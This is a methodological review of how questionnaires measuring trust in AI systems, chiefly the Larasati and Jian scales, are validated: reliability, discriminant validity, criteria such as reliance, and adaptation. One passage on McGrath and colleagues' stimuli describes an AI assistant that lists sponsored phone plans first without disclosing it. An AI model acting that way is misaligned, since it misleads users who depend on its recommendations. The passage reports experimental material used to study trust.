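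The authors could resolve this question by publishing the number of people with two scores, the system each person rated on each occasion, and the averages and standard deviations both times. Until then, the margin of 1.3 points is best treated as a rough illustration. The question doesn't affect the alphas and omegas, but they can't show how stable scores are over time because they come from single occasions.

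### Retest and replication

Larasati and colleagues describe the retest as part of a replication, and they defend using different people by arguing that it makes the results more general. Using new people is good practice in a replication, which checks whether the first sample's results, such as the factors, loadings and alphas, appear again. But a retest has to use the same people, because it checks whether individuals get similar scores twice.

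A scale can pass a replication and fail a retest, or the reverse. Suppose the 16 items mainly capture the respondent's mood. People in a good mood would rate everything highly, so every new sample would produce a high alpha and similar loadings. The replication would succeed, but the retest would fail as moods changed. Now suppose that online workers take "appropriate" to mean effective, while older patients take it to mean ethical. Both groups could give consistent answers in a retest, but the item might relate differently to the other items in each group, which would only show up in a replication with older patients.

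A trust scale needs both tests because its users will rely on both properties. A hospital, for example, will give the scale to people who were not in the original sample. To tell whether a patient's trust has changed after a month with an app, the hospital also has to know how much the score would have changed anyway.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* tested the three-factor structure on 376 new people and then on another 290. The model fitted acceptably both times, with an RMSEA of 0.06 and then 0.07. The retest was a separate study with its own respondents, who each answered twice.

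Larasati and colleagues may already have the data for a proper replication. If the 304 people in the second survey were new, they could fit the eight-factor model to those people's answers and recalculate the eight alphas. The paper doesn't report either result separately for that survey. Similar results would be fairly strong evidence for the scale, because both the people and the material had changed. Poor results would be harder to explain, since the cause could be the new sample or the switch from videos to prototypes.

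## Testing whether the dimensions agree and can be told apart

A scale can give a person the same score twice and still measure something other than trust. To check what it measures, researchers compare its scores with those from other measures. The scores should agree with other measures of trust (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with measures of different things (discriminant validity).

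### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. If a woman rates an app's accuracy 6 out of 7, her score reflects both her opinion of the app and her habits in answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with whatever she reads. To separate the two, researchers need at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

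One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a study of attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers that used an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. These are the correlations for fathers and bosses:

| | Father, interview | Boss, interview | Father, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, interview | 0.64 | | |
| Father, checklist | 0.40 | 0.08 | |
| Boss, checklist | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

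In the interviews, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64. Much of that correlation probably came from the interview method rather than from a general attitude towards authority, because the interview measure of attitudes towards bosses did not agree with the other measure of the same attitudes (−0.10). A researcher who had only the interviews could not have known this.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

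1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially.
2. They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method.

The two measures of attitudes towards fathers correlated at 0.40. This is higher than the correlations between different attitudes measured by different methods (0.19 and 0.08), but lower than the correlation between different attitudes that were both measured by interview (0.64). Campbell and Fiske thought this pattern was typical of research on differences between people.

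A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of the other test. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

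For an app that checks moles for cancer, researchers could ask people to estimate how many of 100 moles it would judge correctly, and to choose one of several such apps to keep on their phones. Ratings of technical competence should correlate more strongly with the estimates than with the choices, and ratings of personal attachment should correlate more strongly with the choices.

### The statistics for a single questionnaire

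Measuring everything twice is expensive, so most researchers use one questionnaire and calculate a few statistics from the answers. We can illustrate these statistics with the four made-up items about a cancer app, two on accuracy and two on liking. Each item loads 0.8 on its factor, and the factors correlate at 0.5.

- Average variance extracted (AVE) is the share of the variance in a dimension's items that its factor explains. With k standardized items, AVE = Σλ²/k, which here is (0.64 + 0.64)/2 = 0.64. The usual minimum is 0.5.
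- Composite reliability (CR) is another name for omega. Here it is 1.6²/(1.6² + 0.72) = 0.78, and the usual minimum is 0.7.
- The Fornell-Larcker comparison requires the AVEs of both dimensions to be higher than their shared variance, which is the squared correlation between the factors. The shared variance here is 0.5² = 0.25, well below 0.64.
- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is r₁₂/√(r₁ × r₂). The numerator is the average correlation between items from different dimensions, and r₁ and r₂ are the average correlations within each dimension. Here it is 0.32/√(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.5. The usual maximum is 0.85 or 0.90.

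In this example, HTMT equals the correlation between the factors. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) showed that HTMT is a new name for an old calculation, the correlation between two scores after correcting for measurement error.

Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measures that are as different as possible. By that standard, AVE and CR are weak evidence of convergence. Two positively worded items with the same answer options, answered by the same person in one sitting, are very similar measures, and their scores will also agree if that person agrees with every statement.

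With only two items per dimension, AVE and CR provide almost no information beyond alpha. If both items have loading λ, their correlation and AVE are both λ², and their CR is 2λ²/(1 + λ²), which is the formula for alpha. In the Larasati scale, for example, the two helpfulness items correlate at 0.77 and have an AVE of 0.769, and the two institutional credibility items correlate at 0.84 and have an AVE of 0.846.

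All eight dimensions pass both thresholds, with AVEs from 0.585 to 0.846 and CRs from 0.724 to 0.914. But two items need to correlate at 0.54 to reach an alpha of 0.70, so any pair that passed the reliability test was almost certain to pass these tests too. Larasati and colleagues concluded that their instrument can measure trust in different ways and still get similar results. All 16 items are ratings of agreement, however, so the ways differ only in the content of the items.

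Cheung, Cooper-Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting reliability, convergent and discriminant validity with structural equation modeling*, recommend statistics like these for research that uses established scales. Their advice explicitly excludes developing new scales, for which they say researchers typically use several methods.

### Which dimensions overlap

The discriminant tests are more informative, because they compare each pair of items with the other 14. Five of the 28 pairs of dimensions have an HTMT above 0.85:

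| Pair of dimensions | AVEs | Shared variance | HTMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and helpfulness | 0.585 and 0.769 | 0.854 | 0.945 |
| Reliability and technical competence | 0.585 and 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.890 |
| Helpfulness and technical competence | 0.769 and 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.873 |
| Faith and personal attachment | 0.708 and 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.872 |
| Faith and institutional credibility | 0.708 and 0.846 | 0.748 | 0.868 |

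The HTMT of 0.945 between reliability and helpfulness implies that the reliability items correlate with the helpfulness items at about 0.945 × √(0.57 × 0.77), or 0.63, on average. The two reliability items correlate at only 0.57, so they are more strongly correlated with the helpfulness items, on average, than with each other.

The overlap among reliability, helpfulness and technical competence is unsurprising, since all three are about whether the app works. Some of their items are also close in meaning. One reliability item is about consistently providing the results the system "is expected to produce". People expect a cancer app to produce accurate results, and one technical competence item is about accuracy. Faith and institutional credibility have less in common in theory, but each has an item containing the words "I am confident".

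The Fornell-Larcker comparison fails for all five pairs and for two more, reliability with personal attachment and reliability with faith. These two have HTMTs of only 0.783 and 0.799, but they fail because reliability has the lowest AVE, so even a moderate shared variance exceeds it.

Rönkkö and Cho consider the comparison badly biased for this reason. In their examples, a scale whose items load 0.72 and whose factors correlate at 0.75 fails, but one whose items load 0.92 and whose factors correlate at 0.91 passes despite the higher correlation. Researchers can therefore improve their chances of passing by writing near-duplicate items, which have high loadings. It would be better to report the correlations between factors with confidence intervals.

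The published figures are also inconsistent. The shared variance of two factors should be the square of their correlation. The Larasati paper gives a correlation of 0.939 between reliability and helpfulness, whose square is 0.882, but lists their shared variance as 0.854. Many other pairs have similar discrepancies, which the paper doesn't explain. If we square the published correlations, eight pairs fail the Fornell-Larcker comparison instead of seven, and faith and personal attachment narrowly pass. Reliability and helpfulness overlap severely on either set of figures.

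### Whether the overlap can wait

Larasati and colleagues report that some dimensions failed these tests. Because the tests of dimensionality and internal consistency went well, they suggest that later research on how the factors of trust affect each other can examine the overlap between dimensions.

The good fit of the eight-factor model is a poor reason to wait, because the model places no limit on how strongly the factors correlate and can fit well even if two of them are practically the same. A more direct test, possible with the data already collected, is to merge reliability and helpfulness into one factor and see whether the fit gets worse. The merged model has seven more degrees of freedom, so its fit would be significantly worse only if its chi-square rose from the eight-factor model's 124 to above about 138.

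Waiting does little harm if researchers use only the total score, since it adds up the overlapping ratings anyway. It matters much more for the eight separate scores. Suppose a designer notices that a patient gave the app a higher score for helpfulness than for reliability. If the two scores vary equally, the share of the variance in their difference that is real is

(average alpha − r) / (1 − r)

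where r is the correlation between the two scores. The alphas average 0.796. The published correlation of 0.939 between the factors is already corrected for error, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.744 between the scores themselves. The result is (0.796 − 0.744)/(1 − 0.744), or 0.20. About 80% of the variation in the gap between these two scores is error, so the designer shouldn't act on one patient's gap. For understandability and faith, whose factors correlate at only 0.479, the real share is about 69%.

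Larasati and colleagues also write that their results "still hold" under a rule by Cheung and Wang, which they describe as requiring correlations below 0.7. But 22 of the 28 correlations between dimensions in their own table are above 0.7.

The original rule, in *Current Approaches for Assessing Convergent and Discriminant Validity with SEM* (2017), is less strict: it requires only that a correlation not be significantly larger than 0.7, so a value of 0.73 could pass. The Larasati paper gives no standard errors for these correlations, but even if they were as large as 0.06, any correlation above 0.80 would be significantly larger than 0.7 in a one-sided test. Eight pairs are above 0.80, so the claim is wrong for the eight dimensions under either version of the rule.

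A single cutoff also hides how much the overlap varies between pairs. Rönkkö and Cho propose grading each pair by the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its correlation. They see no evidence of a problem below 0.8, and call the problem marginal from 0.8 to 0.9, moderate from 0.9 to 1, and severe if the interval reaches 1. The overlap between reliability and helpfulness is at least a moderate problem. It would be severe if the standard error were just over 0.03, which is quite possible with 300 people and two items per dimension.

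### Separation from trust propensity

The scale did better in a comparison with trust propensity, for which Larasati and colleagues used the two questions about healthcare AI that respondents answered before the video. HTMT between these answers and the eight dimensions ranged from 0.37 to 0.66:

| Dimension | HTMT with trust propensity |
|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.368 |
| Helpfulness | 0.404 |
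| Reliability | 0.425 |
| Technical competence | 0.455 |
| User autonomy | 0.492 |
| Institutional credibility | 0.573 |
| Personal attachment | 0.612 |
| Faith | 0.658 |

People's ratings of the apps therefore reflected more than their existing views of medical AI. It also makes sense that those views were most closely related to faith, which includes siding with the system when unsure, and least closely related to whether people felt they understood the app.

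However, this was an easy test to pass. The two questions were about a whole field of technology and came before the video, while the 16 items were about one product and came after it. These differences would lower the correlations even if the scale measured something other than trust. The questions also concern healthcare AI, so they don't show whether the scores are separate from a person's general readiness to trust technology or other people.

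Separating trust from a general good impression of the video would be harder. Researchers could add a few items about how professional the video looked, with the same seven answer options, mixed in with the trust items. If scores on these items correlated at 0.9 with scores for technical competence, respondents would probably have been judging the video as much as the app.

### Merging, rewriting or keeping dimensions

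Rönkkö and Cho recommend first checking whether overlapping dimensions mean the same thing, then looking for faults in the factor model, and finally collecting different data. These checks could lead to several remedies for the Larasati scale.

Merging makes the most sense for reliability, helpfulness and technical competence. Together they resemble what Lee and See called performance, and the published figures imply an alpha of about 0.91 for the six items combined. It makes less sense to merge faith with institutional credibility, because a patient can believe that regulators approved an app and still trust her own judgement more.

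A general factor describes what all eight dimensions share, but adding one to the model doesn't reduce the overlap between the separate scores. Reporting only a total avoids misleading comparisons between those scores, but it also discards the understandability score, which overlaps less with most of the others.

Rewriting the items could make the dimensions easier to tell apart. A reliability item could ask whether the app would give the same result for the same photograph tomorrow, which has little to do with whether that result is correct. The new items would need another round of interviews and another survey.

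Dimensions that correlate strongly may also be worth keeping separate. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which can correlate above 0.99 in the population but have different causes and consequences, so a study may need to measure both. Reliability and competence are also different, since an app that always gives the same wrong answer is reliable but incompetent. If every app in a survey either has both qualities or lacks both, the two ratings will correlate even though people understand the difference.

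An experiment on persuasion by chatbots shows how researchers can decide whether to merge dimensions. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used a scale of trust in AI that Choung and colleagues had published in 2023. Liu and colleagues preferred two factors to three because benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966. Their shared variance was therefore 0.93, higher than the average variance extracted (AVE) for either dimension (0.66 and 0.81). Like Choung and colleagues, they combined the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

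The 403 American participants rated their trust in a chatbot after reading a short description of it and before talking to it. The description presented the chatbot as either American or Chinese, although everyone later talked to the same model. Human-like trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for the chatbot described as Chinese, while functionality trust was practically the same for both. This is good evidence for keeping the two remaining dimensions separate, since a single total would have blurred the difference.

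Even the two-factor model fitted poorly at first. Liu and colleagues traced much of the misfit to two similarly worded benevolence items, one about caring for people's well-being and one about sincere concern for their problems. They let the errors of these items correlate, which lowered the RMSEA from 0.106 to 0.076. Cheung and colleagues advise against correlating errors because it implies an unknown common source, which makes the factor's meaning unclear. They also recommend testing any revised model on another sample. Rewriting one of the two items would have removed the similarity in wording that caused the misfit.

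A similar experiment could settle whether to merge the Larasati scale's reliability, technical competence and helpfulness dimensions. One group would watch a video of an app giving two different results for the same mole, another would see it repeat the same wrong result, and a third would see it give a correct result without saying what to do next. If each fault mainly lowered the matching score, the dimensions would be worth keeping separate despite their correlations. If all three scores fell by similar amounts whichever video people saw, merging them would be better.

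## Comparing scores with other signs of trust

Scores on a trust scale should also relate as expected to a measure outside the scale, called the criterion. This property is called criterion validity. Someone testing a blood pressure monitor can compare its readings with those of a device that doctors already accept. Trust has no such accepted standard, so researchers compare scores with other imperfect signs of trust. If the scores and the criterion disagree, the problem may be in the scale or in the criterion.

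| Criterion | What it can show | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| A single question about trust | Whether the items capture what people themselves call trust | Mood, answering habits and each person's idea of trust |
| A deliberate change in the system's quality | Whether scores respond to the system | Other opinions of the system, such as liking, may change too |
| Intention to use the system | Whether trust goes with a plan to depend on the system | Need, cost and wishful thinking about one's own behaviour |
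| Observed reliance | Whether people with higher scores depend on the system more | Difficulty of the task, self-confidence and time pressure |

### One question as the standard

Larasati and colleagues compared scores on the scale's eight dimensions with answers to a single trust question in their second survey of 304 people. The correlations ranged from 0.58 for understandability to 0.85 for faith, and the other six were between 0.78 and 0.83. They concluded that the scale has concurrent validity, meaning it agrees with a criterion measured at the same time.

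These correlations are high partly because the same people answered the trust question and the scale items in one sitting. Suppose people's real opinions on two questions correlate at 0.5, but 30% of the variance in each set of answers comes from a shared habit of agreeing. The answers then correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Researchers call this increase shared-method inflation. Asking the trust question on another day would remove the inflation caused by passing moods, but not the inflation caused by lasting habits.

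The differences between the eight correlations are more informative than their overall size, because a habit of agreeing with survey items should raise them all by similar amounts. Faith, the dimension closest to willingness to depend, correlates most strongly with trust, and understandability correlates least.

It is also unclear what the single question was. The only likely candidate in the paper's description of the second survey is a question about general trust in healthcare AI. In the first survey, the authors used a similar question to measure trust propensity, and they took its modest relationship with the dimensions as evidence that the scale measures something other than trust propensity. The same question can hardly also serve as the standard for trust. The correlations in the second survey are higher, so the authors may have used a different question, but they would need to publish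 its wording to settle this.

### Sixteen items in one regression

Larasati and colleagues then tested predictive validity, which concerns a future outcome. They used linear regression to predict the answer to the trust question from all 16 items at once. Only the two faith items (0.230 and 0.214) and the first institutional credibility item (0.167) had significant coefficients. The researchers inferred that faith is the only dimension with a linear relationship to trust, and that the 16 items cannot predict trust.

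Neither conclusion follows. A regression coefficient shows what an item adds when the other items stay constant, and items that overlap have little to add. With two standardized items, the coefficient of the first is

b₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the items' correlations with the trust question, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose r₁₂ is 0.84, as it was for the two institutional credibility items in the first survey, and the first item correlates with trust at 0.70. The coefficients then depend heavily on small differences in the second item:

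| Second item's correlation with trust | Coefficient of first item | Coefficient of second item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.81 | −0.13 |

Every relationship in this example is perfectly linear. In the last row, the second item has a negative coefficient even though people who agree with it clearly tend to trust the system more. The two published coefficients for institutional credibility, 0.167 and −0.118, show a similar pattern. The paper could have tested for a curved relationship by plotting trust against each dimension or adding squared scores to the regression.

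The paper's own correlations also contradict the claim that the items cannot predict the answer. If faith scores correlate with trust at 0.846, they alone explain 72% of its variance (0.846²), and adding 14 more items cannot lower that figure. The published confidence intervals are wider than 304 people would normally give, so the correlations may have been corrected for measurement error. Even if so, the observed faith scores would explain roughly 59% of the variance.

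The R² column in the regression table isn't a reliable basis for calculating how strongly the items overlap, because its values don't fit the usual meaning of R². A regression has one R², the share of the outcome's variance that all the predictors explain together, but this column gives a different value for each item, from 0.612 to 0.841. The values can't come from 16 separate regressions of trust on one item each, because both understandability items would then correlate with trust at more than 0.8, while their dimension correlates with it at only 0.58.

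Two explanations remain. The column may give the share of each item's variance that the other 15 items explain. If so, 1/(1 − R²) is the variance inflation factor, the number by which overlap multiplies the variance of a coefficient, and the highest value would be 6.3. Or the column may give the share that the item's own factor explains, which factor analysis software commonly reports. This second explanation seems at least as likely, because the averages for each pair are fairly close to the AVEs from the first survey (0.77 in both cases for helpfulness). If it is correct, the inflation factors can't be calculated from the column.

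If two items correlate at 0.84, the variance inflation factor for each is at least 1/(1 − 0.84²), or 3.4, regardless of the other items. Their standard errors are then at least 1.8 times as large as they would be if the items were uncorrelated, which makes it much harder for either item to reach significance.

Better statistics would still not have tested whether the ratings predict the outcome, because respondents reported both in the same survey. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) set out to test whether the trust people report after one problem is related to whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next, when their own first answer differs from it. A scale for a cancer app needs the same kind of test, with trust measured before the decision.

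### Good and bad systems on video

Another approach is to change the system and see whether the scores change too. Scharowski and colleagues did this with the Jian scale in an online experiment, after publicly registering their hypotheses. They recruited 1,500 Americans through Prolific and kept 1,485. Each person watched two videos in random order, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. For each person, one system worked well and the other failed.

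The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk, apparently without slowing for a pedestrian. This footage came from an earlier study, and the researchers told participants afterwards that the scene was staged.

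After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale, with "AI" in place of "system", and rated their feelings and the risk. Scharowski and colleagues scored trust and distrust separately because the items formed two factors.

| Mean rating | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good vehicle | Bad vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust (1 to 7) | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |
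| Positive feelings (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| Negative feelings (1 to 5) | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Risk (0 to 100) | 8 | 46 | 39 | 89 |

The quality of the system accounted for 45% of the variance in trust scores (η² = 0.45), while the type of system accounted for less than 1%. Trust scores for good and bad systems differed by 2.0 standard deviations for chatbots and 1.6 for vehicles. Positive feelings differed by only about a third of a standard deviation, so the trust items evidently measured more than good mood. But the experiment can't separate trust from a judgement of quality, because a question like "Does this chatbot work well?" would surely have produced a large gap too.

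Participants also rated each system on a second trust questionnaire, and the two sets of trust scores correlated at 0.85. That figure is higher because it combines ratings of the good and bad systems. The correlation among people who watched the same video is about 0.73, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

The experiment shows that the scale can distinguish a working chatbot from one that says the sky is brown, but people's distrust of the second is obvious without a questionnaire. The gap of 2.0 standard deviations is so large that five people per group would usually be enough to detect it. Developers want to compare systems that both work fairly well. If two versions of an app differed by 0.2 points, with the same spread of scores as in the chatbot videos, they would need about 620 people per group. The experiment gives little idea of whether a modest improvement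 in accuracy would change the scores at all.

McGrath and colleagues used written stories that were closer to everyday experience. In one, an AI assistant recommended a phone plan with poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. In another, the assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so. Scores on the Jian scale differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations across several applications. These failures are believable, but the stories describe the fault outright, whereas a real user might never notice that a list was sponsored.

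Effects can be much smaller in other settings. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), whether an adviser made errors accounted for 8% to 13% of the variance in several trust ratings. The comparison with 45% is loose because these ratings came from different questionnaires and concerned the adviser. Still, the size of the effect depends on the manipulation as much as on the scale.

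### Changing one kind of trust at a time

A more demanding test is to change one aspect of a system and check that the matching score changes more than the others. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) applies this test to a semantic differential scale, on which people place a system between two opposite adjectives, such as "unreliable" and "reliable". Because this format has no statements to agree with, people's habit of agreeing affects the scores less. The final scale has 27 pairs, 18 for cognitive trust (such as competence) and nine for affective trust (such as warmth).

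In the first study, 151 people each read two stories about a human or AI assistant. The stories described an assistant that deserved either high or low trust, and did so through either its competence or its warmth. The published regression gives these differences between high and low, on a five-step scale:

| Score | Stories about competence | Stories about warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.06 | 1.52 |
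| Affective trust | 1.34 | 2.26 |

Each score changed most with its own kind of story, which is better evidence than a single large gap that the scale measures more than a general good impression. If it measured only that, both scores would have changed by the same amount with each kind of story. But each score also rose a good deal with the other kind of story, so both clearly reflect a general impression in part.

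The second study tested a milder contrast. ChatGPT wrote the replies of two chatbots, one warm and one not, to a person who felt lonely, and 44 people rated both. Warmth raised affective trust by 0.95 points and cognitive trust by 0.80 on a seven-point scale. Shang and colleagues saw this as a sign that the affective score is more sensitive to warmth, but the gap of 0.15 is too small to support that, given standard errors of 0.28 and 0.23. The scale detected an ordinary difference between two chatbots but did not show which kind of trust had changed.

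In a third study, with 168 people, the researchers varied the chatbot's competence and warmth separately. Warmth raised the answer to a single trust question by about 1.7 points out of 7 when the chatbot seemed incompetent, but had almost no effect when it seemed competent. How much warmth affects people's answers therefore depends on the system, so the single question isn't a neutral standard.

The same kind of test would suit the Larasati scale. Changing only the app's explanation should mainly affect understandability, and changing only its regulatory approval should mainly affect institutional credibility.

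### Intention to use the system

After reading the stories, participants in McGrath and colleagues' studies also rated three statements about whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variance in these intentions, but much of that came from other variables, especially whether the person had read the good or the bad story. For a medical diagnosis app, adding trust scores raised the explained variance from 64% to 88%. Across all four studies, the full Jian scale added 19 to 42 percentage points.

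Trust scores thus relate to intentions even after accounting for the story's direct effect. But "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar statements, and people rated them minutes apart in the same format. McGrath and colleagues warn that people don't always act on their intentions and recommend measuring behaviour.

Some questionnaires include intention in the trust score. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, averaged three items into a trust score, one of which was the likelihood of acting on the recommendation. If such a score correlates with accepting the advice, part of the reason is that people correctly predicted whether they would accept it. Researchers who want to use intention or behaviour as a criterion should keep both out of the scale, or report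 the correlation without the overlapping item.

### What people do with the advice

Reliance is the most convincing criterion because it is a behavior rather than another rating, and Larasati and colleagues call it the better choice for future work. What counts as reliance depends on the situation. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, treats it as leaving the automation on and watching the road less. When an AI gives advice, researchers usually record whether people change their minds. They have to leave out people who agreed with the AI from the start, because those people would have given the same answer without it.

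Kopka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between trust scores on TAIGHA and switching to the AI's advice, based on only 146 people. Trust scores therefore explain about 12% of the variance in switching. The correlation with switching was −0.19 for distrust and only 0.07 for a general propensity to trust technology. This suggests that switching depended on people's attitude to the particular advice and hardly at all on their attitude to technology. But participants filled in the scale after deciding, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice.

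Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists, who are experts in the task, unlike laypeople. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The AI was wrong in five of the 24 cases. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

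WoA = (second rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

If a doctor first answers 40, sees the AI's answer of 80 and moves to 50, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. Scores on a five-item trust scale explained 5.8% of the variance in this measure, a correlation of 0.24.

The paper reports much higher figures for two other measures, where trust supposedly explains 24.1% of the variance in correctly switching to the AI's answer and 21% in correctly rejecting it. These look like correlations mistakenly reported as shares of variance. The F values, 13.9 and 10.2 with about 222 degrees of freedom, correspond to shares of 5.9% and 4.4%, whose square roots are 0.24 and 0.21.

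Doctors who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its correct advice and less likely to reject its wrong advice. So a strong link between scores and reliance would support the scale as a measure of trust, but it would not mean that high scores are good for patients. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) likewise argues that a trust score alone cannot show that someone has good judgement.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a larger correlation between trust and following the AI's advice, but its results are hard to believe. The correlation is 0.425 overall, yet −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three explanation conditions. To produce this reversal, differences between the conditions would have to account for roughly 55% of the variance in both trust and agreement with the AI, which is more than the difference between good and bad systems accounted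 for in the video experiment. An error in coding or reporting seems more likely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the figures but calls the same questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust, which makes it even less clear what the scale measures.

The more credible correlations, 0.24 and 0.35, agree with older research on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed that literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

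### When a weak link counts against a scale

A low correlation between trust scores and reliance is partly to be expected, because reliance has causes other than trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience. Some of these can push trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can make people rely on a machine because they feel unable to manage without it, while the machine's more frequent errors lower their trust. Similarly, a patient who can't get a doctor's appointment for a month may follow an app's advice even though she doesn't trust it.

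The two measures also differ in breadth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. One decision is a poor sample of a person's general tendency to rely on a system, just as one item is a poor sample of an attitude. Suppose trust and that tendency truly correlate at 0.6, the scale has a reliability of 0.74 and a single decision has a reliability of 0.25. The expected correlation is

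0.6 × √(0.74 × 0.25) = 0.26

If researchers average ten decisions per person, the reliability of the behavioural measure rises to 0.77 and the expected correlation to 0.45. The same scale could therefore look weak in one study and respectable in another because the studies averaged different numbers of decisions.

Researchers could use these explanations to excuse any result, so they should decide beforehand what would count against the scale. For the Larasati scale, about 320 laypeople could try a skin app, fill in the 16 items and return the next day to judge 20 photographs of moles. For each photograph, they would give their own answer and their confidence in it, see the app's advice and then answer again. They would earn a bonus for accuracy. With that many people, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.3 is about 0.1 either way.

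A correlation near zero would then be a serious problem, because the study would have ruled out most other explanations for it. People would have had no other source of help, many chances to rely on the app and something to lose. It would be worse if the app made obvious errors on the second day and people stopped following it, but their trust scores stayed the same. The scale would also fail, less obviously, if a single question about liking the app predicted people's decisions as well as the 16 items did.

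## Rewording, shortening or translating a scale

Researchers rarely use a published scale unchanged. For example, a hospital in Spain measuring patients' trust in a chatbot that gives health advice might translate the Larasati items, replace "AI system" with "chatbot" and drop half the items to save time. The published results come from online workers who answered English items about medical apps, so they don't show how well the hospital's questionnaire works.

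Adding one term to the reflective model shows what can change:

x = τ + λT + e

As before, x is the rating, T is trust, λ is the loading and e is error. The new term τ, the intercept, sets how high an item's ratings are at a given level of trust. An item such as "The AI system is sometimes useful" has a high intercept because even sceptics agree with it. Both λ and τ can change with the wording, the system and the people who answer.

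McGrath and colleagues gave the Jian scale to people who had read about different AI applications. One item, "The system provides security," correlated with the rest of the scale at 0.54 to 0.82, depending on the application and the study. Most people can say whether a self-driving car provides security, but the question is odd for an assistant that recommends phone plans.

A scale's correlations with other measures can also change. In the first of their studies, a general propensity to trust machines correlated at 0.53 with trust in a medical app that worked well, but at −0.09 with trust in one that worked badly. A team that had tested only the app that worked well would have been more confident that general propensity to trust machines and trust in a particular app are related.

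Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What can go wrong | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| A new word for the system | The word has other associations, so ratings shift | Give each wording to a random half of the respondents, who all rate the same system |
| A new kind of system | Some items stop making sense | Interviews, then a new factor analysis |
| Fewer items | Part of the construct disappears | Give both forms to the same people on different days and compare both with outside criteria |
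| A new language | Words lose distinctions or gain meanings | Independent translations, interviews, a new factor analysis and a test of measurement invariance |
| A new group of people | Equal trust produces unequal ratings | Interviews and a test of measurement invariance |

### Two validations of the Jian scale

Five of the 12 items in the Jian scale express distrust (e.g. "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system"). The other seven express trust (e.g. "The system is dependable"). Jian and colleagues saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Some researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items, while others score trust and distrust separately.

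Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI" and used the ratings from their video experiment to compare a one-factor model with a two-factor model. McGrath and colleagues ran two studies with 270 Americans each. In the first, each participant read a story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. The second study used a flight booking app instead of the medical app.

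An exploratory factor analysis (EFA) of the first study's answers suggested two factors, roughly trust and distrust. The item about being wary loaded on both, at 0.48 and 0.40. In the second study, McGrath and colleagues ran a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) on two models, both with two factors, that differed only in where they placed the "wary" item.

| Data and model | χ² (df) | CFI | RMSEA |
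|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski, one factor | 2,857 (54) | 0.887 | 0.157 |
| Scharowski, two factors | 1,257 (53) | 0.952 | 0.103 |
| McGrath, two factors, "wary" under distrust | 156 (53) | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| McGrath, two factors, "wary" under trust | 225 (53) | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Two factors describe the answers in the video experiment much better than one. But every RMSEA in the table is above the 0.06 cutoff that both teams cite, so neither team found a model that fits well by every measure. Near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable" may explain some of the misfit.

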